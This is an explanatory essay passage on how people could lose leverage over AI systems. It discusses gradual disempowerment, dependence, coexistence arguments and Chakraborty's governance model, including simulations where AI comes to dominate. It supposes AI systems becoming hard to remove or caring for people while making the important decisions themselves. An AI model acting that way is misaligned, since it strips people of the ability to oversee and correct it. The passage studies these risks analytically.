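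Rainey's other conditions do not hold either. No stable rule passes AI systems from parents to children, and businesses that use AI do not yet reproduce as units. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey's 2026 paper sets out how people could recognize such a transition and does not predict one. A combination of people and AI that evolved as a unit might still not think as one, and *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats what would make it a cognitive individual as a separate question.

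### Losing leverage

People could become subordinate much sooner, without any change in what counts as an individual. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part, for example as workers, customers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people.

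People could become the dependent partner without any AI rebelling. A company may replace its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government may automate its offices to save money. Losing influence in one area can also make it harder for people to recover it in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby against laws that protect workers.

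The deterrence inequality implies that people would be less able to deter harm if they did less of the economy's work. Suppose a government would gain 10 units from a policy that harms its citizens, and the citizens would certainly respond with a general strike. If people do 60% of the work in an economy that produces 100 units, the government loses 60 units to the strike and is worse off. If they do only 5% of the work, it loses about 5 and still comes out ahead. The citizens detect the harm equally well in both cases, but the penalty they can impose, *s*, is smaller in the second.

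The share of work people do is only a rough measure of their leverage, because a few people can hold essential jobs. If AI did nearly everything except repair power stations, a strike by the repair crews could still stop the economy. But that would give power to the crews rather than to people in general, and companies would have a strong reason to automate the crews' jobs next.

People may also keep influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many live well because they vote and have legal rights to pensions and property. Similar rights could protect everyone if AI did most of the work. But pensioners rely on courts and police whose staff expect to grow old themselves. If AI agents did those jobs too, people's rights would depend heavily on who controlled the agents.

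### How dependent people are now

People can use AI heavily without becoming dependent on it. A company that handed most of its programming to AI agents could still take the work back if its programmers had kept their skills, though it might need to hire more of them.

To measure its dependence, the company would have to find out how much its work would slow without the agents and how well its staff could still do the tasks they had delegated. An experienced programmer might easily go back to writing code by hand, but a new one might never have learned how.

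Hendrycks illustrates everyday reliance with people who can barely find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps, and with a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents could not spell "separate". Without a comparable survey from before spellcheckers, that result can't show that software made people worse at spelling.

Hendrycks describes two ways people could lose control as they rely more on AI. AI could make the world more complicated while people become less able to understand it, or events could move too fast for people to decide for themselves. For instance, if a company's competitors act within minutes, a manager who takes a day to check an AI agent's plan may have to stop checking.

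Reliance also makes it harder to reject a bad system. Hendrycks compares this to the internet, whose designers did not plan for today's security problems. Too much now depends on it for anyone to shut it down and start again. An AI system could, without intending to, become similarly hard to remove, for example by helping to build a business so complicated that only AI can run it.

For now, AI depends on people at least as much as people depend on AI. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) lists what people and their institutions supply, including data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. AI-controlled machines might eventually take over much of the physical work, but people can reserve for themselves the power to grant legal permission. That power gives them leverage only if they can still enforce the law.

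### Coexistence without control

A more hopeful argument starts from the claim that powerful agents usually don't try to wipe out weaker ones. People could kill far more bees and jellyfish than they do, but bees pollinate crops, and swimming away from jellyfish is easier than exterminating them. People ignore most other sea creatures. Similarly, criminal gangs and large companies often divide a market because they would lose more by fighting over it.

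Greater capability wouldn't necessarily change this. A more capable AI could harm people more easily, but it could also more easily avoid them, find other resources or arrange a trade. Ants could do useful work for people in small spaces, but people can't negotiate with them as they could with AI, which already shares their language. An AI system might also keep people around in case they became useful later.

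This is a good reply to the assumption that a more capable partner will attack, but it is less convincing as a forecast, because greater capability does not necessarily make every option easier by the same amount. The many species that people ignore are also weak evidence, since people have mostly had no use for the places where those species live. Many rainforest animals disappeared when people cleared the forest for other purposes, without intending to exterminate them. AI systems that needed large amounts of land and electricity could harm people in the same way.

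Even lasting coexistence with AI could leave people dependent on it. House cats live comfortably with people, and many would struggle on their own. An AI system that found people useful might protect and feed them while making the important decisions itself. Some people might accept that in exchange for a longer or easier life, but they would find it hard to change the terms later.

### Keeping the relationship conditional

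Chakraborty proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which AI can develop as long as both sides benefit and people can reverse what it does. The formal model scores a society on safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI's freedom to develop, and subtracts points for conflict. In the model, society changes in whichever direction raises the score fastest.

A much simplified version with invented numbers shows why governance matters in this model. Let *x* be how well people and AI are doing together, with negative values meaning that both are doing badly, and let *g* be the strength of governance. Suppose *x* changes at the rate

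0.1 + (0.5 − *g*)*x* − *x*³.

The 0.1 is support from outside, the 0.5 is how strongly each side's condition reinforces the other's, and the last term prevents unlimited growth or decline. Without governance, society can settle at either 0.79 or −0.57, depending on where it starts. With *g* = 0.2, the bad outcome disappears and society always settles at about 0.67. With *g* = 1, it settles at only 0.19, because strong governance also suppresses the benefits.

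Chakraborty's own simulations, which use more detailed equations, show a similar pattern. The coexistence index in the table is high when human welfare, AI development and governance are all high and conflict is low. The domination index measures AI's advantage over people and their institutions.

| Governance | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
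| None | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Chakraborty also ran the model from 1,225 starting combinations of AI development and governance. About 52% led to coexistence, 41% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side gained much. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and high levels tended to lead to domination. If real societies behaved this way, governance would be most useful early.

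The percentages describe the equations rather than the odds for any real society, as Chakraborty acknowledges. Some of the results follow from how the model is set up. The coexistence index counts AI development as a benefit, so strict rules lower the score even if people are doing well. The formal model assumes that society moves towards better coexistence, whereas Hendrycks and Kulveit's team worry that competition will push it the other way. The model also keeps the strength of governance fixed, so it can't show whether people who are losing leverage could keep their rules in force.

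People could also write rules for both sides into software. A contract on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily alter, could hold a deposit from an AI agent and keep it if the agent broke the terms. The contract could easily check whether a payment arrived, but not whether the agent gave misleading advice. It would also deter only an agent or owner that cared about losing the deposit.

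Chakraborty's emphasis on reversibility is more relevant to dependence. When the consequences are uncertain, AI systems should prefer actions that people can pause, undo or correct. To take work back from AI, people must also still be able to do it. A hospital could run one ward without AI for a day each month, which would take extra time but show what its staff could still do. A contract that let the hospital switch to another company's AI would protect it from a bad supplier, but leave it just as dependent on AI.
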